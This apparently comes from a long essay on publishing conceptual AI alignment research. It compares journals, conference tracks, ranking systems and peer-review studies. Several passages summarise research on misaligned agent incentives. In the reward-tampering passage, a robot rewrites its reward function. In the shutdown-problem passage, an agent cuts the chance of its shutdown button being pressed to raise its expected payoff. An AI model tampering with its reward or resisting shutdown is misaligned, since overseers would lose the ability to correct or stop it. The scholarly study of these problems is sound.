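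The paper suited *The Journal of Philosophy* because philosophers had argued for decades about which theory handles such puzzles correctly. Its relevance to alignment is less direct. Developers can run many copies of an AI system, and other systems may be able to predict what it will do, so its designers need to know how it should reason in such cases. Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (March 2017) presented the theory as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. The journal accepted a revised version in late 2019 and published it in May 2020, more than three years after the first release.

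The editors rejected *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a longer defence of the same theory. Schwarz, who refereed it, had recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit it after major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round. His many complaints included that they hadn't mentioned two earlier, closely similar proposals, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and had ignored most formulations of causal decision theory.

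Schwarz also pointed out a gap in the theory. To evaluate an option, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't actually give. Under the ordinary rules of logic, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so the agent could conclude anything about what would happen. This objection tests an argument far more thoroughly than anything in the NeurIPS or ICML review forms, and it needed no experiment.

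Levinstein and Soares left the same gap open in the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but they admitted it plainly, set it aside for future work, and credited Gauthier and others with related ideas. They also worked through rival philosophers' versions of causal decision theory. Schwarz thought the rejected paper had failed mainly because it wasn't clear and accurate enough, not because its authors were outsiders. The comparison partly supports him, but Levinstein was a professional decision theorist and each paper had its own referees, which could also explain the different outcomes.

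### Reward tampering in *Synthese*

*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021) is closer to machine learning. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked when a system trained to maximise a reward would have a reason to interfere with the process that produces the reward. Suppose a robot earns one point for each part it assembles and can assemble ten. It could also rewrite its reward function to award 100 points for doing nothing. A robot that maximises its points by any available means will rewrite the function.

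*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a plain-language account by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter of their work, calls the solution to this version of the problem current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The robot judges every plan by the reward function it has now. If it rewrote that function it would assemble no parts, which earns no reward under the current function, so it has no reason to do it. The paper also covers agents that leave the function alone but tamper with its inputs. It represents each design as a diagram of causes and effects to work out what an agent has an incentive to influence.

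In 2017 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had already announced a *Synthese* special issue, "Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence", which invited papers on causality and decision making from philosophers and AI researchers. A paper that used causal diagrams to answer a question about an agent's reasons for acting fitted that call well.

Machine learning researchers did cite this work. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a 2020 IJCAI paper, discussed its analysis of how an agent might manipulate the people giving it feedback. The IJCAI paper cited the 2019 preprint, which reached machine learning researchers before *Synthese* published the article. Hutter's university lists 50 citations of the journal article in the database Scopus, but that total doesn't separate machine learning papers from philosophical ones. Machine learning papers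 that cite *Cheating Death in Damascus* or the shutdown paper described next are harder to find, though that is weak evidence that nobody in the field reads those two papers.

### The shutdown problem in *Philosophical Studies*

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) took up the question that Soares and his coauthors had left open in *Corrigibility*: how to design a useful agent that tries neither to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button nor to cause them to press it. The agent in the earlier example gets 10 for carrying on with its work and 4 for shutting down. If there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, its expected payoff is 7. Interfering to cut that chance to 10% raises the expected payoff to 9.4.

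That example assumes an agent that maximises expected value, as the earlier theorems on the problem did. Thornley proved three theorems from weaker assumptions about preferences, such as that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to stop people pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed.
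- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of those preferences.
- A patient agent will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The theorems are useful to designers because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. For each condition, designers can check whether they could train a useful agent to violate it and whether that would help. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that clearly met both tests.

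He had to persuade philosophers that this was their business. He conceded that the problem is more engineering than philosophy, and proposed "constructive decision theory" as a third branch of decision theory, concerned with how people want artificial agents to behave. He expected the solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that those conditions make the agent safe to shut down, and a way to train the agent to meet them. He argued that philosophers have experience with the first two and could work with machine learning engineers on the third. *Philosophical Studies* suited the paper because decision theorists read the journal, and because the paper could run to 28 pages, with room for detailed conditions and a proof in an appendix.

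The paper also had readers from both fields before publication. Thornley, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thanked philosophers, alignment researchers including Soares, and two anonymous reviewers for the journal. Thornley posted the paper on arXiv in March 2024, in the artificial intelligence category. The journal accepted it a month later and put it online about ten weeks after that, on 19 June.

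### Special issues

Journals sometimes publish special issues, in which guest editors collect papers on a theme they have chosen. A special issue on AI safety removes the risk that an editor will consider alignment outside the journal's scope. *Philosophical Studies* announced one in 2023, with papers due on 1 November, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that ran a fellowship for philosophers that year. Its editors were Cameron Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher, and Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs CAIS. Few philosophy journal editors come from machine learning, so authors had an unusual chance to have an editor from each field handle their work.

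The journal has continued to publish on the subject with *What is AI safety?* (2025), which argues that the field covers all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this view, bias, misinformation and privacy belong to the field as much as the topics its researchers have traditionally treated as central. The paper also recommends judging all such efforts on their merits. Like the ICML position paper that separates three concepts of alignment, it gives an account of what a field is about, which is a normal subject for a philosophy paper.

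Later special issues of *Philosophical Studies* have moved away from alignment. John-Stewart Gordon and David Gunkel edited one on superintelligent robots, with a call broad enough to include questions about control and a deadline extended to 31 October 2025 (Gordon 2025, *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*). Philosophical Studies' *Generative AI Companions* (2026) called for papers, due on 1 June 2026, on what chatbot companions are and what follows morally from having a relationship with one. A paper on corrigibility would hardly have fit that call and would have had to go through the journal's ordinary submission process. Like workshops, special issues on a given subject may not recur, but a paper in one still carries the journal's name on a CV.

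### New journals

The newest option for formal work is the *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy*. LMU Munich announced on 4 August 2026 that it had opened for submissions (*Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions*). Its subjects include decision theory, formal ethics and philosophy of AI. Neither authors nor readers pay, and reviewing is double-anonymous.

According to the *About the Journal* page of the Journal of Mathematical Philosophy, an associate editor reads each paper and should decide within three weeks whether to reject it without review. Papers that pass usually go to two referees. The journal has 29 associate editors, so a decision-theoretic paper on shutdown has a good chance of reaching one who knows the subject.

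The off-switch paper would fit the journal well because it uses mathematics to solve a decision problem about an artificial agent. The journal requires formal or mathematical methods, or philosophical inquiry into them, so an informal essay on what it would mean for a machine to want something belongs elsewhere. One possibility is the journal *Philosophy of AI*, which has organised special issues, including one on language and AI that called for papers of around 8,000 words.

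Publishing early in a new journal carries the same risk as publishing in the Alignment Journal, though new philosophy journals can become selective quickly. Daily Nous' *The First Year of Political Philosophy (the Journal)* reported that *Political Philosophy* received 374 submissions in 2024, its first year, and accepted 7% of them. The journal made 99% of its decisions within three months.

### Two audiences

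A philosophy department's hiring committee will recognise *The Journal of Philosophy* at once. A machine learning committee may never have heard of it, and won't find it in a conference ranking. Even alignment researchers may need its standing explained. When MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that the journal had accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, it added in brackets that the journal had been "previously voted the second-highest-quality journal in philosophy". Similarly, a philosopher who lists an ICML position paper may have to tell colleagues what ICML is and why a conference paper matters.

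Researchers who publish in both fields seem to have written little about how hiring committees read their CVs, and more about the difficulty of getting readers to consider their work. Thornley opened his paper by persuading philosophers to consider an engineering problem. Schwarz published his referee report partly to explain to Yudkowsky's admirers why functional decision theory "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy". These researchers may have trouble with hiring too, but their papers don't show it.

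There is also a case that philosophy already gives conceptual work full credit, so the disadvantage exists only for people who want jobs in machine learning. Philosophy journals have no separate track for arguments and no title prefix that a committee could hold against the author. Judging by Schwarz's account, outsiders can also meet the journals' standards. He thought that even the paper he had criticised heavily could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions.

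Philosophy journals are a good outlet for someone who wants a post in a philosophy department, if there are enough such posts, but a poor one for a doctoral student in computer science. At a university such as the Technion, which requires a paper at a leading conference, an article in *Philosophical Studies* wouldn't meet the requirement however good it was. Publishing there could also prevent the student from presenting the same result at NeurIPS or ICML, which don't accept work that a journal has already published.

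An author who wants credit from both fields therefore usually has to write two papers with different contributions. For shutdown, an author could follow Thornley's division of labour and publish the conditions and proofs in a philosophy journal and the training method, with experiments, at a conference. A purely conceptual paper is harder to divide because there may be no second result to report. Its author can still reach machine learning readers by posting a preprint. If the paper argues for a position, acceptance by a philosophy journal should satisfy arXiv's rule, but that could take a year or more.

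## How rankings, universities and employers count each format

The Technion's rule that doctoral candidates need a paper at a conference of the highest rank relies on a ranking of conferences. The compilers of the best-known lists wrote their rules for full conference papers and journal articles, and they have not said how position papers count. Authors have to work this out from the written rules and the way databases classify the papers.

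### CSRankings

The website CSRankings ranks computer science departments by how much their faculty publish at the most selective conferences. The computer scientist Emery Berger maintains it, mainly for people choosing a doctoral programme. The site's *FAQ* concedes that this method is bean-counting, but says the aim is to "count the right beans". The AI conferences it counts include NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* marks all five as CSRankings conferences, but not AISTATS, a respected conference on AI and statistics.

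CSRankings probably counts an eight-page ICML position paper as much as a main-track paper. It has no rule about tracks, it requires papers to be at least six pages long, and it takes its data from dblp, which lists ICML's position papers with the rest of the conference.

The site's own reasoning supports that result. According to *Computer Science Rankings*, the description that accompanies CSRankings' code, the method is hard to game because publishing at these conferences is hard. In 2025 the NeurIPS position-paper track was harder to get into than the main track, so selectivity gives no reason to leave its papers out. Berger has also had little reason to write a rule for position papers because there are so few of them. In 2024, ICML's 75 position papers made up 0.8% of the 9,364 papers published by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

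CSRankings splits credit for a paper equally among its authors. A professor who writes a position paper alone earns the department 1 point, while one who writes a large experimental paper with nine coauthors from elsewhere earns it 0.1. In a 2017 blog post, *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org*, the cryptographer Matthew Green objected that this favours theory, because theory papers usually have fewer authors, and that people who do both kinds of work would have a reason to prefer whichever raises the ranking. He was writing about computer security, but conceptual alignment papers with one or two authors would gain in the same way.

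A position paper has a small effect on a department's overall CSRankings score. CSRankings adds 1 to the department's points in each research area, multiplies the results together, and takes the nth root, where n is the number of areas. For example, a department with 9 points in machine learning and 3 in theoretical computer science scores √(10 × 4), or about 6.32. A machine learning position paper that a professor writes alone raises this to √(11 × 4), or about 6.63. If the professor has three coauthors from elsewhere, the same paper raises it to only 6.40.

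Only full-time, tenure-track faculty who can supervise a computer science doctorate on their own can earn these points. A philosophy professor with an ICML position paper earns nothing unless a computer science department has given them that right. Independent researchers and students also earn nothing, but students still take a share of the credit as coauthors. Green pointed out that a professor who adds a student to a paper therefore lowers the university's ranking.

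CSRankings doesn't include workshops in its list of conferences, and many workshop papers would be too short to count anyway. Journal articles don't count either. In *Some shortcomings of CSRankings*, Fournier-Viger called this a bias because several countries value journals more than conferences. According to the FAQ, *Science* and *Nature* are missing because dblp doesn't index them. dblp does index JMLR, but JMLR papers still earn no points because the ranking is built on conferences. Presenting a TMLR paper at NeurIPS under the journal-to-conference scheme shouldn't help, since the paper doesn't enter the conference proceedings.

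A new alignment conference such as ILIAD, whose first proceedings had nine papers, would have trouble getting into CSRankings. CSRankings adds a research area only if at least 50 R1 institutions, the most research-intensive American universities, have published at its top conferences in the past ten years. It also requires all the conferences in an area to be roughly equal in submissions, selectivity and impact, so that authors have no reason to aim for an easier one.

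### CORE

CORE is an Australasian ranking that grades computing conferences from A* down to C. Universities in many countries use it because it covers hundreds of conferences, whereas CSRankings covers only the top few in each area. CORE's *About the db* explains how to look up a conference, compare its rank across editions and read the documents behind any change since 2013.

CORE ranks whole conferences, so a university that uses its list has to decide for itself whether ICML's rank applies to a position paper. Someone who looks up "ICML" will probably give the paper full credit without considering its format, unless the "Position:" in its title makes them ask about it. A workshop paper could also get full credit if its author lists it only as "ICML 2026".

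Lists also disagree about the conferences themselves. CSRank, a table that compares CORE's ranks with those of the China Computer Federation, shows the Conference on Information and Knowledge Management as an A in CORE and a B in the Chinese list. The leading conference on geographic information systems is an A in CORE and a C in the Chinese list. For a paper outside the few conferences that every list ranks at the top, the choice of list can matter as much as the choice of track.

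### The China Computer Federation's list

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computing, sorts conferences and journals into three classes. Unlike CSRankings, its list is meant as a reference for universities and research institutes when they evaluate people. CCF's *Catalogue of Recommended International Conferences and Journals* (2013) defines class A as the very few top venues in the world, class B as well-known and very important venues, and class C as venues that researchers recognise internationally.

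Among conference papers, CCF counts only those published as a "full paper" or "regular paper", which excludes short papers, posters, demo papers, technical briefs and summaries. By the 2019 edition it also excluded workshops that accompany a conference, according to *CCF Officially Releases Its Catalogue of Recommended International Conferences and Journals* (2019), a Chinese trade-press report. A paper like *Corrigibility* therefore doesn't count, even though it was published at a workshop of AAAI, a class A conference.

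CCF wrote this definition before position-paper tracks existed, and its wording can be read as including or excluding position papers. An ICML position paper is as long as a main-track paper and goes through full review, so it seems to be a "full paper", but a strict evaluator could still say that "regular paper" means one from the regular competition. CCF also excludes posters, which it lists beside short papers and demos, so it evidently means papers that a conference accepts only as posters. But NeurIPS and ICML present most of their main-track papers as posters too, so an author who writes "NeurIPS 2026 (poster)" on a CV risks having a full paper excluded.

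CCF also treats journals very differently than CSRankings does. CCF's *Recommended International Academic Journals*, its list for AI, puts *Artificial Intelligence* and JMLR in class A, level with NeurIPS and ICML. In a Chinese department, *Discovering Agents* and *Reward is Enough*, both published in *Artificial Intelligence*, would count as much as a NeurIPS paper, while CSRankings would give their authors no credit. JAIR is in class B, as are COLT and UAI. The AI list contains no philosophy journals, though CCF's interdisciplinary list extends beyond computing and puts the cognitive science journal *Cognition* in class B.

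New outlets may wait a long time to be listed by CCF. The 2019 edition came out more than three years after the previous one and added only one conference to the AI section, in class C. ICLR began in 2013 and isn't in CCF's own copy of the AI list, though a newer version apparently includes it. An unofficial compilation, *CCF Ratings in AI*, puts ICLR in class A and moves IJCAI down to class B, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF-Recommended International Conferences* also has ICLR in the top class. TMLR appears in neither the official copy nor the compilation. If ICLR took more than ten years to get in, the Alignment Journal's first authors shouldn't expect the journal to be listed in time to help them.

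When a venue's class changes, the value of papers already published there can also change. "The Off-Switch Game" appeared at IJCAI in 2017, when the conference was in class A. An evaluator who applies the newer list to old papers would now record the paper as class B.

### What universities do with the lists

Chinese researchers put these classes on their publication lists. *RegionCache* by Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), an IJCAI paper about image generation, is listed with "CCF B" after the reference on one author's faculty page. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can judge the paper by the letter alone. An ICML position paper would be listed as "CCF A" in the same way, though someone might object to the label.

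Universities also adapt the lists. Peking University's *Recommended Journals and Conferences for the Intelligence Discipline* accepts everything in CCF's classes A and B and adds other journals, including *Cognitive Psychology* and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* publishes reviews and opinion articles, so it might be a recognised outlet for a conceptual paper about minds in general that treats AI systems as one case. A department could add *Synthese* or *Philosophical Studies* in the same way if enough of its members wanted to.

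The committee that awards Tsinghua University's computing degrees drew up *Recommended Conferences and Journals for Computer Science* (2019) as part of the basic requirements for students' research. The list has two classes, and the committee encourages students to aim for class A first. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are all in class A, so Tsinghua recognised ICLR well before CCF did. COLT is also in class A, one class higher than on CCF's list, which makes a purely mathematical alignment paper more valuable to a student at Tsinghua. IJCAI and UAI are in class B, and the list predates TMLR.

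The seven notes at the start of Tsinghua's list don't mention tracks, short papers or workshops. In the fifth, the committee says the list is an important basis for judging students' work but not the only one, and that evaluators should consider a paper's real contribution to science and technology. A student with a strong paper in an unlisted journal could appeal to that note, though arguing for an exception is harder than pointing to a class on the list. The university has since changed its arrangements at least in part. In October 2023 its graduate school compiled a *Catalogue of Important International Conferences*, organised by department.

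American departments seem to rely more on letters and explanations than on graded lists. The CRA statement that Swarthmore sends to its tenure committee helps with a NeurIPS position paper as long as the committee sees the paper as an ordinary conference paper. If a committee member asks what a position paper is, the department still has to explain.

### Assessment that ignores the venue

Some institutions have promised not to judge papers this way by signing the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which grew out of a meeting of journal editors and publishers at a cell biology conference in 2012. Signatories agree not to judge the quality of an individual article by journal-based measures such as the impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. DORA also asks institutions to tell early-career researchers explicitly that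 a paper's content matters much more than which journal published it.

DORA ought to help an author who publishes in a new journal. A committee that follows it should judge the off-switch paper by its content, whether it appeared in JMLR or the Alignment Journal. But the text is about journals, because it was written with the life sciences in mind. A computing department could sign it and keep using conference ranks without breaking its wording, though this would go against its spirit.

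Universities that sign DORA promise to judge papers by their content rather than their venue. This promise is harder to keep for conceptual papers, because a committee of machine learning researchers may not know whether a distinction between kinds of deference is new or important. They will then look for a substitute for that expertise, and the venue is the easiest one to use, despite the promise. A published review summary, like the Alignment Journal's, would help somewhat.

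### Employers outside universities

CCF wrote its list for universities and research institutes, and CSRankings is for prospective students. AI companies, government safety institutes and non-profits don't have to use either, so an applicant's chances there depend more on the wording of the job advertisement and on who reads the applications.

Read literally, "publications at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR" in a job advertisement includes position papers but not TMLR articles. A "record of research" or "equivalent experience" could include a TMLR article, a preprint or a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. If the listed publications are a requirement rather than an example, a recruiter who has never heard of the Forum may reject a good theorist before any researcher sees the application. At a small alignment organisation, the first reader may be a researcher who has already read the applicant's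 posts, in which case the venue hardly matters.

### One paper, published five ways

Suppose a doctoral student and her supervisor, a computer science professor, write a paper distinguishing four ways an AI system could defer to a person, with the student as first author. They could send it to the NeurIPS main track as "Concept & Feasibility", to ICML's position-paper track after adding a recommendation, to a NeurIPS safety workshop, to TMLR, or to *Philosophical Studies*. The table shows what three evaluators would record for each outlet if it accepted the paper.

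| Outlet | CSRankings: the professor's points | CCF's AI list | Rule requiring a first-author paper at a top-ranked conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track | 0.5 | Class A | Meets it |
| ICML position-paper track | Probably 0.5 | Class A if it counts as a "full paper" | Probably meets it |
| NeurIPS workshop | 0 | Does not count | Does not meet it |
| TMLR | 0 | Not listed | Does not meet it |
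| *Philosophical Studies* | 0 | Not listed | Does not meet it |

The position paper does much better than its reputation might suggest. But both entries with "probably" depend on nobody having made a rule against counting position papers, and a university could make one at any time. A conference may also publish a new track separately, as NeurIPS did when it started its datasets and benchmarks track in 2021. A strict evaluator could have treated those separate, associated proceedings as a different publication. By 2024, the proceedings page for a paper in that track, such as Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues' *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), gave the main NeurIPS volume followed by the name of the track. If position papers carry a similar label, an evaluator will be able to separate them from other papers even when the title has no prefix.

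TMLR papers get the least credit for the work involved. A paper may go through months of review by three reviewers and several rounds of revision, yet all three evaluators record it the same way as a workshop paper. A committee that follows DORA would be an exception. So would a philosophy department judging a *Philosophical Studies* article, which it would consider the best of the five results.

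The professor and her student may also prefer different outlets. The professor would lose half a point on CSRankings by choosing TMLR, but few people would notice the loss, and she may prefer the journal for its more careful reviews. If the university has a rule like the Technion's, that choice could leave the student without the paper she needs to graduate.

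## What studies of citations, peer review and careers show

A position paper can earn full points on CSRankings and still go unread, and a good paper can be rejected because of the reviewers it happened to get. Researchers have measured which papers get cited and how consistently conferences choose papers. They have mostly studied machine learning as a whole, so their results may not fully apply to conceptual alignment work.

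### Citations of position papers

Comparing citations of position papers and main-track papers from the same ICML year would be the most direct test of whether position papers find readers, but a published comparison is hard to find. The nearest substitute is dipplestix's *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), a personal web page that covers ICML papers from 2013 to 2025 but has no category for position papers. Its median citation counts are 48 for the 2,098 papers that ICML chose for talks, 24 for the 2,548 spotlights (papers that the organisers single out for attention) and 6 for the 9,684 ordinary posters.

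These medians are a poor benchmark for position papers. Talks are about 15% of the sample, but ICML gave talks to only about 5% of its papers in 2024, so many of the talks must come from earlier years and have had more time to be cited. The page also records some missing counts as −1.

Medians are still the right measure, because a few papers collect a large share of the citations. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports that at ten computer science conferences, the ten most cited papers received an average of 47% of each conference's citations, while the less cited half of papers received between 9% and 17%. ICML posters have a mean of 90 citations, fifteen times the median. The mean is even less reliable in a small track, because one paper with 1,000 citations would add about 13 to the mean of 75 position papers but less than 0.4 to the mean of 2,600 main-track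 papers.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues), from ICML's 2024 position track, argued that different neural networks are converging on the same way of representing the world. Quanta Magazine (2026) was still reporting on the idea and its critics a year and a half after the conference. But the paper's success is weak evidence of how arguments without data fare, because it included experiments showing that distances between items become more similar across vision and language models as the models get larger. Its four authors also worked at MIT, and ICML gave them a talk, both of which may have helped.

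Talks would distort a simple comparison of position papers with main-track papers, because ICML seems to give talks to a larger share of position papers. ICML also gives position papers their own award (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*), so they don't compete with thousands of main-track papers for that attention. A fair comparison would match each position paper with main-track papers from the same year, on a similar subject, with the same kind of presentation and equally well-known authors. It would also separate position papers that contain experiments from those that don't. Only a handful of conceptual alignment papers appear each year, so even a careful comparison might not reveal much about them.

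### How often two committees agree

Twice, in 2014 and 2021, the program chairs of NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. In 2021 they picked a random 10% of submissions, gave each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people into two committees. The committees didn't know about the experiment. The authors did, and answered both sets of reviews. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compared the results with those of 2014:

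| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The chance figure for 2021 assumes that each committee accepted 22.7% of papers at random, which would make them disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had run the process again. The 23% disagreement rate may be too low, because it counts the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews as agreement. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%.

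The people who had handled the disputed papers told the chairs in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way, and in only 7% that the other committee had been right. In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. A theoretical alignment paper can therefore pass review with a broken theorem if its committee misses the error.

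Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed the 2014 data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. After correcting for how harsh or generous each reviewer was, they estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable relation to citations seven years later (a correlation of 0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

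More recent figures also suggest that committees and readers value different papers. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) compares 1,014 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS chose for talks between 2021 and 2025 with 260 of the most cited papers from those years. Only 49 papers are in both groups. Authors seem to know things about their own papers that committees miss. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that the papers authors ranked highest among their own ICML 2023 submissions went on to collect significantly more citations than the ones they ranked lowest, whether or not ICML had accepted them. Employers may therefore learn more by asking candidates to name their best paper than by counting the venues they have published in.

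### What noise does to a track with few places

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out how often the committees would have disagreed if NeurIPS had accepted fewer or more papers. The right-hand column gives the figures for committees choosing at random.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (talks and spotlights only) | 88.8% | 96.9% |
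| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (the actual decisions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The 2025 position-paper track at NeurIPS accepted about 8% of the papers it considered in full, which lies between the top two rows. If its reviewing was as noisy as the main track's in 2021, another committee would have rejected between 63% and 89% of the 40 accepted papers. The comparison with talks and spotlights is fairly close, because both the area chairs who chose those and the position-track chairs selected papers partly for their interest to a broad audience. A small group of chairs making every final decision might be more consistent than hundreds of area chairs, but their consistency would partly reflect their own taste.

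Suppose a good paper has a 50% chance of acceptance each time its author submits it to a main track, and a 25% chance at a position track that accepts 8% of submissions. After two attempts, its chance of being accepted is 75% at the main track and about 44% at the position track. Good papers vary in strength, so this is a simplification, but it shows how a strict limit on places can delay careful authors by a year or more. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that making a conference much more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary, but making it somewhat less selective would not. That supports NeurIPS's plan to bring the position track's acceptance rate closer to those of its other tracks in 2026.

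ICML's position track may have become just as selective. It received 743 submissions in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), which reports an experiment that the conference hosted. If ICML accepted about 75 of them, as it did in each of the two previous years, the acceptance rate was 10%. At the conference's overall rate, it would have accepted nearly 200. The track had its own reviewers and area chairs, so submissions did not go to reviewers who had signed up to judge experiments.

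Noise can also help unpopular kinds of work. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong, for instance if they accepted papers according to the number of references. They wrote that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because consistent ones could shut out a particular type of paper. A conceptual paper rejected for lacking experiments might get a more sympathetic committee next time. Neither NeurIPS experiment compared kinds of paper, so it isn't known whether conceptual papers suffer mostly from bad luck or from a prejudice that most committees share.

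### Recht's criticism of conference review

The machine learning researcher Ben Recht takes a harsher view. His 2026 argmin post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* describes ICML's attempt to control the use of language models in reviewing. ICML surveyed 500 reviewers about two possible policies and received 74 answers. It then adopted both, and assigned some reviewers to the one that banned language models. The organisers hid watermarks in the papers to catch reviewers who broke the ban. They flagged about 800 reviews, checked each by hand and rejected 500 papers by the offending reviewers.

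Recht thought all this effort was protecting a process that was "already meaningless", because it would approve a random 20–25% of submissions as suitable for a CV. In the NeurIPS experiments, committees did about 35% better than chance on ordinary acceptances, which doesn't support "random", but only 8% better on talks and spotlights, which comes close to supporting it. Recht also overstated ICML's submissions by about a third, putting them at over 33,000.

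His deeper complaint is that each new rule makes reviewing more mechanical, and so easier to hand over to a machine. This matters especially for conceptual work, because reviewers have no checklist for judging an argument, and a reviewer who doesn't think the argument through can write little except that the paper lacks evaluation.

### Unusual work and delayed recognition

Conceptual researchers often say that their work looks strange at first and proves its worth later. The best-known evidence for a general effect of this kind comes from outside computing. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel if the pair was unlikely. For example, the first paper to cite both a decision theory journal and a neuroscience journal would have scored highly.

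Wang and colleagues applied this measure to 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001, across all disciplines. Highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited, but they tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected. NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, adds that counting citations over a short period and focusing on prominent journals can hide the value of such work. Funders who rely on early citations and famous journals may therefore reject the research most likely to lead to breakthroughs.

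The measure is imperfect, because a paper can cite an odd mix of journals without containing a new idea, or introduce an important concept while citing only familiar literature. The novel papers may also have appeared in journals with lower impact factors because their authors preferred specialised journals or had fewer suitable ones to choose from, rather than because higher-impact journals rejected them.

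Some of these findings plausibly apply to alignment. A paper on shutdown that draws on philosophy and reinforcement learning combines distant fields, and reviewers from one of them may not see its value. Wang and colleagues warned against judging novel research by the standards of a single discipline. Delayed recognition is also a serious problem for doctoral students, whom committees will judge within a few years. The 2015 workshop paper *Corrigibility* seems to have gained recognition slowly.

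But the study covers journal articles from 2001, while alignment researchers publish mostly at conferences and online, and cite many preprints and forum posts that a journal-based measure would miss. It also found that novel work is riskier. The average novel paper may deserve more patience than it gets, but that doesn't help predict whether a particular conceptual paper will succeed like *Corrigibility* or be forgotten. There may be many strange papers that readers ignored for good reason for each one that succeeded.

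### Do publication rules push researchers towards experiments?

Position-paper tracks are a good place to look for this pressure because they are supposed to welcome arguments. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) examined all 191 submissions from 2025 whose text and reviews were public. They used a language model to classify each paper by its main claim and by the kind of evidence or practical proposal it was built around.

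About three-quarters of the papers (143) called for changes to an existing practice, such as a flawed benchmark. Only 33 proposed a direction that the field wasn't yet pursuing, as a research agenda usually does. Although the rules allow pure argument, nearly half of the papers centred on a measurement study, and only 24 had no benchmark, experiment, dataset or similar object.

The reviewers' scores don't account for this. On a scale of 1 to 10, the 24 papers with nothing of this kind averaged 6.51, slightly above measurement studies (6.40) and critiques of existing benchmarks (6.02). Papers that proposed new directions scored about the same as those that criticised current practice. Yang and colleagues' figures show no preference for claims that reviewers can check, although they suggested that overworked reviewers have one.

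The pressure could still affect what researchers write before they submit anything. Yang and colleagues proposed that a critique gives a young researcher a solid publication, while a paper proposing a new direction may look like speculation to a hiring committee. Researchers who expect this would write the critique, and reviewers would never see the other paper. This is plausible, but Yang and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis and had no data on hiring. A simpler explanation is that most machine learning researchers are experimentalists and write what they know how to write.

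The public papers may not be typical. Authors can hide a rejected paper, and Yang and colleagues could see only 55 of the 456 that NeurIPS rejected after considering them in full. If purely conceptual papers got worse reviews and were hidden more often, the ones still public would look better than conceptual papers as a whole. The classification is also rough. A second language model agreed with the first on the type of claim for 85% of papers, but they agreed on how strongly a paper was linked to evidence for only half.

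Some of the pressure against position papers was once explicit. When judging a paper's quality, reviewers at NeurIPS 2014 had to consider, "Is this a complete piece of work, or merely a position paper?" NeurIPS now has a track for position papers, but researchers who learned to review under the old instructions are still senior members of the field.

### Is the filtering fair?

Conferences may be right to favour experiments. A reviewer can test the claim that a benchmark has a flaw by running it, but the claim that researchers should study deception before anything else depends on how the next decade of research goes, and careful people can disagree about it indefinitely. Conferences that accepted such claims freely might fill up with essays that nobody can act on. Yang and colleagues want more papers proposing new directions, but they took this objection seriously and said they wouldn't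 defend a track full of grand proclamations.

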